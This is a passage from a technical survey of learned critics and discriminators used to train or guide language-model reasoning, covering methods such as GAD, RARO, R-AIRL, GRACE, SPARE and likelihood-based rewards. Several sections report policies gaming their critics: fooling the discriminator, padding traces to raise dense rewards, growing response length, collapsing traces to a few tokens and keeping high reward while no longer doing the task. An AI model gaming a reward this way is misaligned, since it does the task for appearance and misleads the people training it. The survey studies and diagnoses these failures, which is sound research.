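Ma and colleagues add a shorter memory to GAD, a pool of 4,096 comparisons that each contain a prompt, the teacher's reply and an earlier student reply. Half of every critic batch comes from the pool, and these comparisons replace fresh ones, so the critic trains no more than in GAD.

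Their example has two kinds of reply. The teacher gives the better kind 80% of the time, the student currently gives it 20% of the time, and it makes up 50% of the pool. The better reply scores 2.77 above the other with fresh negatives and 2.01 above it with the pool. That change alone would not affect the policy, since GRPO's standardisation cancels it. The pool affects the policy when it changes the order or relative spacing of three or more kinds of reply, as in the table.

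Old negatives also introduce an error. If the student catches up with the teacher and gives the better reply 80% of the time, a critic trained on fresh negatives would score both kinds of reply equally. If the pool still contains the better reply only 50% of the time, the critic scores it 0.77 higher than the worse one. This pushes the student to give it more often than the teacher does, until the pool catches up. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate overall if it reduces random variation by more than it increases this error. Whether that condition holds has to be tested by experiment.

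They trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on about 192,000 replies from GPT-5 Chat. Three judge models then scored the students' answers on four sets of prompts. The pool beat plain GAD in all 24 comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.0 points when averaged over the four sets. With Google's Gemma as judge, the Qwen student averaged 42.4 before training, 45.1 after GAD and 47.0 with the pool. The comparisons share prompts and reference answers, so they are not independent. They also measure how much judges like a chat reply, which is only indirect evidence about reasoning.

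The logged values also became steadier. Before each of 748 updates in one run, Ma and colleagues recorded how often the discriminator preferred the teacher's reply to a fresh student reply.

| Discriminator accuracy | GAD | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over time | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest value | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Updates below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

Accuracy below 0.5 means the discriminator scored most of the student's replies above the teacher's, so the student had found a way to fool it. Accuracy rarely fell this low, even without the pool. It averaged about 0.9, so the discriminator could still easily distinguish the student from the teacher while the student improved.

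The pool covers only the last 16 steps, about 2% of the adversarial phase, so it can't retrain the critic on a trick that the student stopped using 100 steps ago. The gains therefore probably come more from a steadier reward than from a longer memory. The two final discriminators also scored the same 128 groups of replies, and their rankings within a group had an average correlation of 0.80. So the pool changed the reward, but Ma and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the change caused the better results.

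A replay buffer doesn't prevent all oscillation. In RARO's poetry runs with a seven-billion-parameter model, the policy and critic rewards oscillated despite the buffer, and the validation score, from GPT-5 as judge, rose and fell around an upward trend. Cai and colleagues suggest that the critic may be responding to temporary quirks in the policy's poems, or that the task may have several equally good styles that are favoured in turn. Either way, the quality of the final model depends on when training stops, and choosing that moment requires a judge other than the critic.

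### A critic that cannot tell the answers apart

A critic that must judge a hard integral without writing out any working will rarely reach the 55% confidence above which choosing an answer earns more reward on average than declaring a tie. It therefore learns to always declare a tie, which gives every attempt by the policy the same reward.

The critic gets stuck as well. If all its sampled verdicts are ties, they all receive a reward of 0.55, and GRPO has no better verdict to reinforce. The run without critic reasoning still scored 35.9%, above the untrained model, perhaps because Cai and colleagues report the best saved version of each run, which could date from before the collapse.

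Ties reduce noise when the critic *can* tell good answers from bad. If the policy's answer is identical to the expert's, a forced choice gives the policy a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and the resulting advantages of about ±0.5 push it in arbitrary directions. With ties allowed, every such attempt gets a reward of 0.6, so these attempts don't change the policy. Training can therefore still be healthy at a tie rate of 70%, because the other 30% of verdicts separate better answers from worse ones.

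### A reward that rises without better answers

The failures so far show up in the critic's logs, for example as flat or swinging rewards. A failure is harder to notice when those logs suggest success. For Qwen2.5-7B on the MMLU-Pro exam questions, Fanconi and colleagues plot the average learned reward, the critic's accuracy, and the policy's accuracy on held-out questions. In some runs the reward rises, or the critic's accuracy falls towards 50%, with no lasting gain on the held-out questions. They call this reward–task decoupling and find it more often when the critic scores more tokens.

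R-AIRL's labels depend on the final answer, so a critic accuracy of 50% doesn't mean that the policy has matched the expert, as it would in the theory of adversarial training. However good the policy became, a critic that judged correctness would still tell right answers from wrong ones and stay well above 50%. In the dense variant, somewhat low accuracy may be harmless, since the opening tokens of a trace reveal little about whether its final answer will be correct. But a fall in accuracy during training suggests that the critic is getting worse at judging correctness.

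Reward granularity made a large difference to the final policy on GSM8K, though not for every model. The figures are percentages of held-out problems solved.

| Policy | Sparse (last token) | Interval (every 15th token) | Dense (every token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |

Across three datasets and three policies, the sparse reward was the best of the three rewards in seven of nine cases. Fanconi and colleagues think this is because scoring every token amplifies the critic's mistakes. In the policy update, R-AIRL averages a trace's token scores into one number, standardises it within the group, and gives every token in the trace the resulting advantage. The policy therefore can't learn from a dense critic which token was at fault. It only receives an average of many doubtful scores instead of one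 fairly reliable score at the end.

Suppose a 100-token trace is sound for 90 tokens, which score +1 each, and then goes wrong, so that the last ten score −3 each. Its dense reward, the average over its tokens, is +0.6. A correct trace in less familiar wording scores +0.5 on every token, so the dense reward ranks it below the wrong one. The sparse reward is −3 for the wrong trace and +0.5 for the correct one, which is the right order. The policy could also raise its dense reward by padding. If the wrong trace restated the problem for another 100 tokens at +1 each, its average would rise to +0.8 without the policy solving any more problems.

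Clipping the scores doesn't help in this example. With limits of −1 and +1, the ten bad tokens pull the average down less, so the original wrong trace's average rises from +0.6 to +0.8. Fanconi and colleagues varied the limits on GSM8K for a three-billion-parameter Llama policy, scoring the ends of steps.

| Limits on token rewards | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54 |
| −1 to 1 | 57 |
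| −3 to 3 | 54 |
| −5 to 5 | 58 |
| −10 to 10 | 52 |
| None | 58 |

The results have no trend, and the run without limits tied for best. Standardisation probably explains much of this, because it already removes the overall scale of the rewards. Every run also used the KL penalty, a replay buffer of the 50 most recent batches and the three critic updates, and clipping could matter more without these other stabilisers.

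### What to log

- **Spread of rewards within each group.** If it stays near zero in most groups, the policy is learning nothing. The critic may be rejecting every attempt or calling every comparison a tie.
- **Critic accuracy on fresh samples.** A value near 100% from the first steps suggests an easy style cue, and dips below 50% suggest that the policy has found a trick. Batches need equal numbers from each source, as in *Right in the Right Way*. With eight attempts for each human solution, a critic that always answered "policy" would be right 89% of the time.
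- **Critic accuracy on a fixed set of old policy samples.** If it falls while accuracy on fresh samples holds up, the critic is forgetting and needs more replay.
- **Share of ties.** A stable share below 100% is compatible with learning. A climb to 100% means that the critic can't do the task, and it may need room to reason.
- **Rewards of policy and critic over time.** If one rises as the other falls, over and over, the policy is probably cycling through tricks.
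- **Length of responses.** Growth well beyond the expert's length often means that the policy is exploiting the critic.
- **Accuracy on held-out questions with known answers.** If it stays flat while the learned reward climbs, the reward has come apart from the task. A few hundred checked questions are enough to detect a large gap, and where no answers can be checked, people or a separate judge model have to rate samples instead.

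## Using the critic to guide or select answers

Training reinforces whatever the critic scores highly, so the policy learns to exploit the critic's mistakes. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the policy fixed and using the critic only when the policy answers questions. In reranking, the policy writes several complete solutions, and the one the critic scores highest becomes the answer. In guided decoding, the policy writes several versions of the next step, keeps the one the critic scores highest, and continues from there.

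Selection limits how much harm a bad critic can do. Suppose one in 1,000 of the policy's solutions contains a trick that the critic always scores highest. With 16 samples per question, reranking would pick the trick on about 1.6% of questions. In training, GRPO would reinforce the trick every time it came up, and it could spread to nearly every solution. More generally, if the policy writes a solution with probability π, reranking 16 samples returns it with probability at most 16π. Guided decoding loosens this limit because each step brings a new set of candidates. If each candidate step had a one-in-1,000 chance of containing the trick, then with 20 candidates at each of five steps, the trick would appear in about 9.5% of solutions.

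The frozen critic from Wu and colleagues needed a format penalty in training. If it were used to select answers instead, it could at worst pick a badly formatted answer that the policy already tended to write. But selection uses extra compute on every question and never improves the policy.

### GRACE: choosing one step at a time

*GRACE* (Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2023) is the first clear example of a critic that guides reasoning step by step. (An unrelated 2025 method from Apple, which writes rewards as code, has the same name.) Khalifa and colleagues noticed that language models often assign a higher probability to a wrong next step than to the correct one. On one GSM8K problem, LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, gave the correct step a much lower probability than several wrong ones. The correct step was still among the candidates, so a critic could in principle find it.

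To train such a critic, they sampled about 100,000 solutions per task with wrong final answers, so each contains at least one mistake. To find the mistake, they lined up each solution with the reference using the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which finds the way to pair up two sequences with the lowest total penalty and can leave items unpaired. The penalty for pairing two steps is the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

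If a policy answers the baker's question with "4 × 12 = 48. 48 + 20 = 68.", the algorithm pairs its first step with the reference's first step and accepts it because both give 48. It pairs the second step with "48 − 20 = 28", which gives a different number. In the resulting training example, the good step after "4 × 12 = 48" is "48 − 20 = 28" and the bad one is "48 + 20 = 68". The algorithm stops there, because any later step would build on a mistake. If the policy skips a reference step, the algorithm inserts it and continues. If the policy adds a step, the algorithm counts it as bad, which can penalise a valid but different method.

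The good step in every example comes from the reference and the bad step from the policy, so the critic could again learn to recognise who wrote a step. This does less harm than in training, because all the candidates at decoding time come from the policy. A critic that had learned only this would give them similar scores and help little in choosing between them, but it would not push the policy towards the reference's style.

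The critic outputs a score D for a step, given the question and the steps before it. Its loss on each example is

max(0, ζ − [D(good) − D(bad)]),

where ζ is a fixed margin. With ζ = 1 and scores of 0.4 and −0.1, the loss is 0.5, and it falls to zero once the gap reaches 1. The choice of loss mattered a great deal. On GSM8K validation problems, GRACE solved 38.2% with this loss, 37.6% with a pairwise logistic loss like GAD's, and 16.8% with ordinary cross-entropy. Decoding only has to rank steps that follow the same prefix, and the first two losses train exactly that comparison.

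At each step, the policy samples a set of candidates s and keeps the one with the highest value of

(1 − β) log p(s) + β D(s),

where p(s) is the policy's own probability for the step and β sets the critic's influence. The example below uses invented numbers for three candidates after "4 × 12 = 48".

| Candidate | p | D | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
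| 48 + 20 = 68 | 0.50 | −2.0 | −0.69 | −1.35 | −2.0 |
| 48 − 20 = 28 | 0.10 | +1.0 | −2.30 | −0.65 | +1.0 |
| 48 − 12 = 36 | 0.01 | +1.5 | −4.61 | −1.55 | +1.5 |

Without the critic, the policy adds the 20 sold rolls instead of subtracting them. Selecting by the critic alone gives a step that needlessly subtracts a tray, because the critic happens to overrate it. The correct step scores highest for any β between about 0.35 and 0.82. Khalifa and colleagues saw the same pattern in accuracy, which rose as they increased β from zero and fell once β was too high.

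Their results date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, since a four-billion-parameter policy in R-AIRL's experiments solves about 90% of GSM8K problems. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-Large, a Google model with 778 million parameters, on each task. They did not fine-tune LLaMA-7B, but prompted it with six worked examples. The critic had about 340 million parameters. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

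| Method | FLAN-T5, GSM8K | LLaMA-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA-7B, MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token each time | 26.9 | 12.9 | 54.0 |
| Verifier model picks a complete solution | 20.5 | 9.6 | 46.4 |
| Majority vote | 33.3 | 20.7 | 78.9 |
| GRACE | 34.3 | 16.2 | 84.9 |
| GRACE with majority vote | 36.3 | 30.9 | 94.6 |

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples many solutions (here 40 for FLAN-T5 and 20 for LLaMA) and returns the most common final answer. It beat GRACE's single solution for LLaMA on GSM8K, but combining the two worked best throughout. A calculator did the arithmetic in these experiments, so the gains came from choosing better operations rather than from avoiding arithmetic errors such as "4 × 12 = 46".

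The verifier model did worse than no selection. Khalifa and colleagues think this is because it learned from labels based on final answers, so solutions like attempt B counted as good. When they used only reference solutions as good examples, the verifier improved but still did worse than majority voting and GRACE, so the labels explain only part of the failure.

Some evidence suggests that GRACE also made the reasoning sounder. Khalifa and colleagues asked people to check solutions to 200 GSM8K questions that both GRACE and the unguided policy had answered correctly. They found major mistakes in the reasoning of 9% of the unguided solutions (18) and 5% of GRACE's (10). With so few flawed solutions, chance could explain the difference, though GPT-3.5's judgements also favoured GRACE.

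A critic can't choose a good step that the policy never proposes. On a task of tracking shuffled objects, LLaMA-13B using GRACE with voting reached only 34.4% accuracy, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, probably because most of the candidates were wrong.

### SPARE: a language model labels the steps

GRACE compares each policy step with a single reference step by checking one number. In *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025), a language model does the comparison. Given the question, the reference solution and the policy's solution, it goes through the policy's steps in a single pass. For each step, it lists the related reference steps, explains its judgement and labels the step correct or incorrect. A step can match several reference steps, as "4 × 12 − 20 = 28" does in the baker's problem. About a fifth of the steps that Rizvi and colleagues labelled by hand needed this kind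 of match.

SPARE's labels agreed with the hand labels on 87.5% of steps in GSM8K and 76.2% in MATH, a set of competition problems. The usual automatic alternative runs many continuations from each step and counts how many reach the right answer. It agreed with the hand labels about as often, on 87.3% and 76.4% of steps, but used 2.3 times as many tokens.

A critic trained on SPARE's labels tends to approve solutions too readily. Rizvi and colleagues tested critics on the MATH part of ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution. Their Llama-based critic passed 91.6% of the correct solutions but found the first error in 6.1% of the faulty ones. A critic trained on human step labels passed 90.1% of the correct solutions and found the first error in 48.0% of the faulty ones.

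How much the critic helps select answers depends on the task. The next table gives accuracy for an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy, with 20 samples per question. In a weighted vote, each sample counts in proportion to its critic score.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Weighted vote, critic trained on final answers | SPARE critic's top pick | Weighted vote, SPARE critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.9 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
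| MATH (500 problems) | 23.4 | 23.8 | 20.9 | 24.1 |
| Multi-step question answering | 19.7 | 34.8 | 34.9 | 32.1 |
| Spatial reasoning | 25.4 | 41.7 | 43.7 | 39.6 |

Critics trained on step labels scored at most two points higher than critics trained only on final-answer labels. Both kinds of critic helped far more on the last two tasks, where the most common answer is usually wrong. On MATH, choosing the SPARE critic's top-ranked answer did worse than a simple vote.

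### A larger model as the critic

Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, train no critic at all. A small model proposes several continuations, each 20 tokens long, and a larger model scores them without writing anything. The score of a chunk is

average log π_large − average log π_small,

where each average runs over the chunk's tokens. This has the same form as the likelihood-ratio reward, with a larger model in place of the copy fine-tuned on demonstrations.

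Subtracting the small model's log-likelihood can change which chunk is chosen. Suppose one chunk averages −0.30 under the large model and −0.20 under the small one, and another averages −0.40 and −0.90. The large model alone would favour the first chunk, but the difference favours the second, at +0.50 against −0.10 for the first. In the paper's experiments, the difference beat the large model's log-likelihood alone by two to three points on average.

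They compared several ways of using 32 samples, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the scorer.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, one solution | 55.6 | 52.8 |
| Majority vote | 79.7 | 63.0 |
| Large model ranks complete solutions | 80.7 | 52.6 |
| Large model ranks 20-token chunks | 92.5 | 68.8 |
| Trained 72-billion-parameter critic ranks steps | 92.3 | 69.8 |
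| Large model writes the solution itself | 94.8 | 78.0 |

Ranking chunks worked as well as using a much larger critic trained for the job. Ranking complete solutions on MATH did no better than taking a single sample, and accuracy fell from 55.8% with eight samples to 52.6% with 32. A larger pool is more likely to include a wrong solution that the critic overrates, so the critic's errors affect selection too.

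Chegini and Feizi conclude that selecting among finished solutions is too late, because the small model may already have gone wrong in all of them. Their results only partly support this. On MATH, at least one of the 32 solutions was right for 83.8% of problems, so most failures came from poor ranking. Averaging likelihood over hundreds of tokens can easily hide one bad step. Chegini and Feizi also found that the large model gives longer steps a higher average likelihood, so they use chunks of equal length.

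Using the critic during decoding rather than afterward does seem to help a weaker policy. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model and eight candidates, guided decoding solved 71.3% of GSM8K problems. Eight complete samples included a correct solution for only 70.5%, so even a perfect selector could not have matched guided decoding.

Chunk selection passes on the large model's style as well as its judgement. On MATH, the small model's solutions averaged 652 tokens on their own and 492 with chunk selection, closer to the large model's 385. The method also takes more compute than it may seem to. With 32 candidates, the large model reads 640 tokens for every 20 kept, although it can read them in parallel.

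### Reranking with R-AIRL's critic

Fanconi and colleagues reused the critics from R-AIRL's training to rank 16 sampled solutions per question by average token reward, with more weight on later tokens. Across three policies, three datasets and three reward densities, the critic's pick beat a randomly chosen sample in 26 of 27 settings. The exception was a one-point drop for Llama3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro.

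The largest gain, 17.4 points, came where training had gone worst. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4% on GSM8K with the dense reward, and reranking raised this to 55.7%. That is still below the 70.1% that plain supervised fine-tuning achieved with a single sample, so the gain reflects the damage to the policy as much as the quality of the critic.

Fanconi and colleagues also tested each critic separately from the policy it trained, by using it to rerank samples from the supervised fine-tuned policy, which had never trained against a critic. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B.

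| Critic | Policy trained on its reward, one sample | Fine-tuned policy, critic picks from 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 85.8 | 81.4 |
| Interval | 78.8 | 78.4 |
| Dense | 38.4 | 81.2 |

Training on the dense critic ruined the policy, but the dense critic selected answers about as well as the sparse one. This is the clearest evidence that selecting answers with a critic is safer than training on it. A good critic can still help more in training. The policy trained on the sparse reward scored higher with one sample than the fine-tuned policy did with 16, and reranking its samples raised its score to 88.8%.

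Reranking answers can also show that a critic has improved when training the policy with it doesn't. With a three-billion-parameter Qwen policy on GSM8K, reranking gained 8 points when the critic learned from answer agreement alone, and 10 to 18 points when it also learned from damaged copies of expert traces. The policy's single-sample accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%. By contrast, Khalifa and colleagues found that artificial errors didn't help GRACE, because they were too easy to spot and unlike the model's own mistakes.

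How much the critic adds depends on the number of samples. These are GSM8K accuracies for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B policy with the sparse critic.

| Samples | Critic's pick | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.1 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| 5 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| 8 | 80.6 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| 16 | 81.4 | 85.7 | 86.5 |

The critic is most useful when there are only two samples, because two samples rarely settle a vote. With 16 samples, majority voting without a critic beat the critic's pick in 13 of 18 combinations of policy, critic and dataset on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. Weighting the votes by the critic's scores beat plain voting in 15 of the 18, but usually by less than two points. A critic therefore improves on voting only slightly when a question has a short answer and many samples can be drawn. Voting can't choose between essays, though, because it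 needs answers that can match.

The critics also worked on tasks they had not been trained on. Fanconi and colleagues applied interval critics trained on each dataset to the fine-tuned policy's samples on every dataset, and all 18 combinations improved on random choice. A Qwen3-4B critic trained on GSM8K raised MMLU-Pro accuracy by 9.3 points, while one trained on MMLU-Pro raised it by 1.9, possibly because lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions make the MMLU-Pro labels less reliable. The results for critics trained on medical questions need checking, because their gains on the other two datasets equal, to the decimal, the gains of the critics trained on those datasets in all four cases. This may be a copying error.

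Transfer doesn't show what the critics measure. They may have learned something general about sound reasoning, or they may have learned general signs of a bad solution, such as rambling or never reaching an answer.

### RARO's tournament

RARO's critic compares two answers, so it can't rank a list directly. Cai and colleagues use it to judge a knockout tournament among the policy's own answers. The critic gives four verdicts on each pair, and the first answer advances if it wins at least three. Otherwise the second does. Sixteen answers take 15 matches and 60 verdicts, so each question takes 76 runs of the model, including the 16 that generate the answers. If only one of the 16 answers is correct, it has to win four matches in a row. A critic that gets each match right 80% of the time would pick it 41% of the time, so the method works best when several answers are right.

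On DeepMath, the tournament raised accuracy at every model size.

| Policy size | One answer | Tournament of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 41.6 | 53.6 |
| 3 billion | 47.5 | 57.9 |
| 7 billion | 57.8 | 68.4 |

Cai and colleagues compare these gains with those of verifier-trained policies when an answer key picks the best of 16 samples. They describe the two rates of improvement as similar, which holds for the largest model, where both methods added nearly 11 points. At three billion parameters, however, the answer key added 20 points and the tournament about 10. The critic did especially well on Countdown, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Selection raised RARO's policy from 54.4% to 75.0%, above the verifier-trained policy, which rose from 57.7% to 71.0%.

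The tournament helped little in poetry, the only task that could not have had an answer key. GPT-5 preferred the seven-billion-parameter policy's poem to the published one 25.0% of the time, whether the policy had one attempt or 16. The average score for its poems rose only from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. The critic had learned to tell the policy's poems from published ones, which is a different problem from choosing among the policy's own poems. It also can't judge a poem by working out the answer, as it can with a mathematics question.

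## Problems with more than one correct solution

A mathematics question with one right answer can still have several right solutions. In a problem from a 2019 American school competition, a child has two red cubes, three blue and four green, and builds towers eight cubes high, leaving one cube over. How many different towers can the child build? Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, sort the human solutions into two methods:

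- Method A counts by the colour of the leftover cube. There are 280 towers if it is red, 420 if it is blue and 560 if it is green, which makes 1,260.
- Method B puts the leftover cube on top. Each eight-cube tower becomes exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so the count is 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1,260.

A tempting wrong route is 8!/(2!3!4!) = 140, which arranges eight cubes but divides as if all nine were there.

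Suppose the expert nearly always uses method A, the policy prefers method B, and a critic that reads whole traces trains on the naive split, which labels all expert traces good and all policy traces bad. The critic's ideal logit is then log(p_E/π). The last column gives the GRPO advantages for ten attempts in the policy's proportions. The probabilities are invented.

| Route | Expert | Policy | Logit | Advantage |
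|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.98 | 0.2 | +1.59 | +1.96 |
| Method B | 0.01 | 0.6 | −4.09 | −0.62 |
| Wrong route | 0.01 | 0.2 | −3.00 | −0.12 |

Method B is correct but scores below the wrong route, because the expert rarely uses either and the policy uses method B more often. Training pushes down each method B attempt about five times as hard as each wrong attempt. If each route's probability changes in proportion to its current probability times its advantage, about 94% of the probability that method A gains comes from method B and 6% from the wrong route. A verifier would give both methods +0.5 and the wrong route −2.0.

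If training reached its optimum, the policy would copy the expert and be right 99% of the time, up from 80%, and would lose only method B. The danger is greater when the policy can't carry out method A reliably, because training then moves it away from a method it can use.

Fanconi and colleagues sort traces by answer agreement, so the policy's method B attempts now count as good. If there are many problems like this one, each with one expert trace and ten policy attempts, and the wrong route always gives the same wrong answer, the ideal logits become +3.53 for method A, +3.13 for method B and −5.66 for the error. The advantages, in the same order, are +0.58, +0.47 and −2.00, almost the same as the verifier's.

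This doesn't help traces that are partly right. If a policy counts 280 and 420 correctly but gets 540 for the last case, its whole trace is labelled bad, just like the trace that ends in 140. Traces that reach the right answer by bad reasoning also score too high. A policy could overlook the word "eight", arrange all nine cubes, and still get the correct answer of 1,260. If a third of the method B attempts were misreadings of this kind, their logit would also be +3.13. The naive split would at least score them far below zero, though only because the expert never writes them.

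### How often correct solutions diverge

How much this matters depends on how often models solve problems in ways that their demonstrations don't cover. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared the solutions of 13 models with human solutions to competition problems. A language model summarised the technique in each solution and grouped similar solutions. On average, 24% of a model's correct solutions were in groups with no human solution, with a range of 14% to 32% across models. Conversely, 31% of human solutions were in groups with no model solution.

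Much of the gap was in two fields. In number theory, models often used obscure results from the literature. In geometry, they often used coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers, and 47.3% of GPT-5.4's geometry solutions matched none of the human solutions. Petrov and colleagues did not collect every human solution, so some of these techniques are probably less unusual than they appear. But a critic has the same limitation, because it learns only from the demonstrations collected.

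Most problems also have more methods than one demonstration can show. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found 217 human strategies for 80 competition problems on the website Art of Problem Solving, an average of 2.7 per problem. Four leading models each solved at least 95% of the problems. When asked for several distinct strategies per problem, they recovered between 46% and 69% of the human ones and together produced 50 valid strategies that were not in the collected solutions.

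These counts depend on what qualifies as a different method, and people don't always agree on that. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), 17 annotators with engineering-related degrees judged whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Each of the 80 pairs received two independent judgements, which agreed 80% of the time.

There is less evidence on how many methods a policy loses by training against a critic. The closest measurement is the drop in policy entropy during rePIRL's training. Wu and colleagues saw almost the same drop with a verifier's reward alone, so it seems to come from reinforcement learning in general and not from imitating an expert. Entropy is also a poor measure of how many methods a policy uses. For example, a policy that chooses evenly between two methods in its first sentence and is then certain of every later token has very low average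 entropy but still uses both methods.

### More demonstrations, ties and looser alignment

Collecting several demonstrations per problem may not capture the other correct solutions, because repeated samples from one expert mostly use the same method. Wu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write four demonstrations for each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems, or 28,000 per field. With the probabilities in the example, four demonstrations would include method B only 4% of the time, and it would take 69 to raise that chance to about 50%.

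Demonstrations from different experts work better. If a second expert uses method B as often as the first uses method A, and half the demonstrations come from each, the ideal logits become +0.91 for method A, −0.19 for method B and −3.00 for the error. Method B is now above the group's average, so GRPO reinforces it. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' study, the four models together recovered 81% of the human strategies, while the best single model recovered 69%.

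Asking one expert for several methods is cheaper but can reduce accuracy. When Petrov and colleagues asked models for several methods at once, the average number of distinct methods per problem rose from 1.78 to 2.39, but the median model's accuracy fell by 11 points. Without a way to check the extra demonstrations, they would add errors to the set treated as good.

Allowing ties in pairwise comparison has limited benefit if the critic reads the whole trace. When the expert uses method A and the policy uses method B, the odds that the first trace is the expert's are 294 to 1, so an ideal critic would not declare a tie. The policy earns 0 for method B, which is better than scoring below the wrong route but only equal to it. In RARO, the policy would earn the tie reward because the critic reads only the answers, and both are 1,260.

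Step alignment of the kind GRACE uses can handle a skipped step, but these two methods have almost no steps in common to align. Method A's working contains 280, 420 and 560, and none of these numbers appears in method B. SPARE's looser matching could pair method B's one calculation with the final sum. But the language model that does the matching would have to work out the mathematics itself to decide whether putting the leftover cube on top is valid, with little help from the reference.

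### Scoring a trace by the reference answer

A different approach is to grade only the answer and leave the trace free. An exact match is too strict for long answers, so several methods instead measure how likely the reference answer becomes once the policy has written its trace. For a question x, a trace z and a reference answer a, the reward can be

log π(a | x, z).

The policy itself supplies this probability, so this approach needs no critic, and the policy doesn't have to write an answer. If the policy assigns 1,260 a probability of 0.9 after either valid method and 0.02 after the wrong route, the reward is −0.11 for each valid method and −3.91 for the wrong route. The misreading that arranges nine cubes gets the same reward as the valid methods if it leads to 1,260 just as reliably.

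In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Ariel Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several versions of this reward. One uses the probability without the logarithm. On average, it equals the reward from a verifier that gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, but it is less noisy. It fails on long answers, whose probabilities are close to zero. If the policy gives each of 200 reference tokens a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. A trace that raised each token's probability to 0.55 would bring the total to about 10⁻⁵², which is still effectively zero, but it would raise the log-probability by about 19. Another version averages the token probabilities, which keeps the reward from vanishing.

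The models have three billion parameters and were trained on short-answer mathematics, where a verifier can check the result, and on written proofs, where it can't. These results are for Qwen2.5. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns the reference answer a higher probability, and its minimum is 1.

| Reward | MATH, most likely answer (%) | MATH, sampled answer (%) | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, trace length (tokens) |
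|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.2 | 16.6 | 3.27 | 226 |
| Verifier | 55.9 | 55.4 | – | – |
| Probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 3.27 | 225 |
| Average probability | 57.4 | 47.3 | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 2.77 | 5 |

On MATH, all the rewards did about equally well when the model gave its most likely answer. The log-probability reward did worse on sampled answers, probably because it penalises confident mistakes so heavily that the model spreads its probability over several plausible answers.

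On proofs, the traces shrank to five tokens of formatting, and the perplexity matched that of supervised fine-tuning on the proofs with no trace. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, shorter traces tended to go with higher reference likelihoods, which pushed the policy early on towards writing less. A length penalty and a stronger KL penalty both kept the traces but made the results worse. The traces also collapsed with Llama and on a set of general instructions.

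Proofs also bring back the problem with multiple methods, because the reference answer is itself a solution by one method. If the reference proof counts towers by cases and the policy's trace outlines method B, the trace makes the reference text less likely and lowers the reward. An empty trace avoids that penalty, which may be another reason for the collapse.

### Weighting the tokens that depend on the trace

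Most words in a long reference answer are about equally likely whatever the policy has reasoned, so an average over all of them hides the few that matter. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, estimate that typically only 2–3% of tokens respond to the trace. Their Reasoning Reflection Reward (R3) gives these tokens more weight:

r = Σⱼ wⱼ · clip(π(yⱼ | x, z, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)), with wⱼ proportional to exp(ωσⱼ).

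Here yⱼ is the j-th token of the reference answer, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of its probability across the group's traces. The constant ω, between 1 and 2 in the experiments, sets how strongly the weights favour tokens whose probabilities vary. A probability's standard deviation is at most 0.5, so no token can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. The clipping may therefore matter as much as the weights. It flattens probabilities above roughly 0.85 or below roughly 0.05, where differences between traces are mostly noise.

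In one example, the task was to revise a paragraph to answer reviewers' comments. One trace correctly noticed that a section of the paper had moved and planned the revision around that, while another gave up. A plain average ranked the trace that gave up higher, because the better trace made the token "2" in the reference less likely. R3 ranked the better trace higher.

R3 can still reward useless answers, because GRPO only compares the attempts within a group. If all of them are bad, GRPO reinforces the least bad one, and in one run the policy stopped revising paragraphs while its reward stayed high. Xu and colleagues therefore have a language model write yes-or-no requirements for each question and check that the reference answer meets them. The algorithm discards a group if no attempt meets one of the requirements, or if any attempt in the top quarter by R3 meets fewer than 60% of them.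 A second filter keeps mainly the questions on which the reference tokens vary most between traces.

The first two columns below give the percentage of comparisons in which the trained model's answer beat the untrained model's. The third is an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and the last is accuracy.

| Reward | Paragraph revision | Medicine | Contracts | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
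| Untrained model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Average probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| R3 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| R3 with requirements | 61.6 | 56.1 | 80.8 | – |
| R3 with both filters | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

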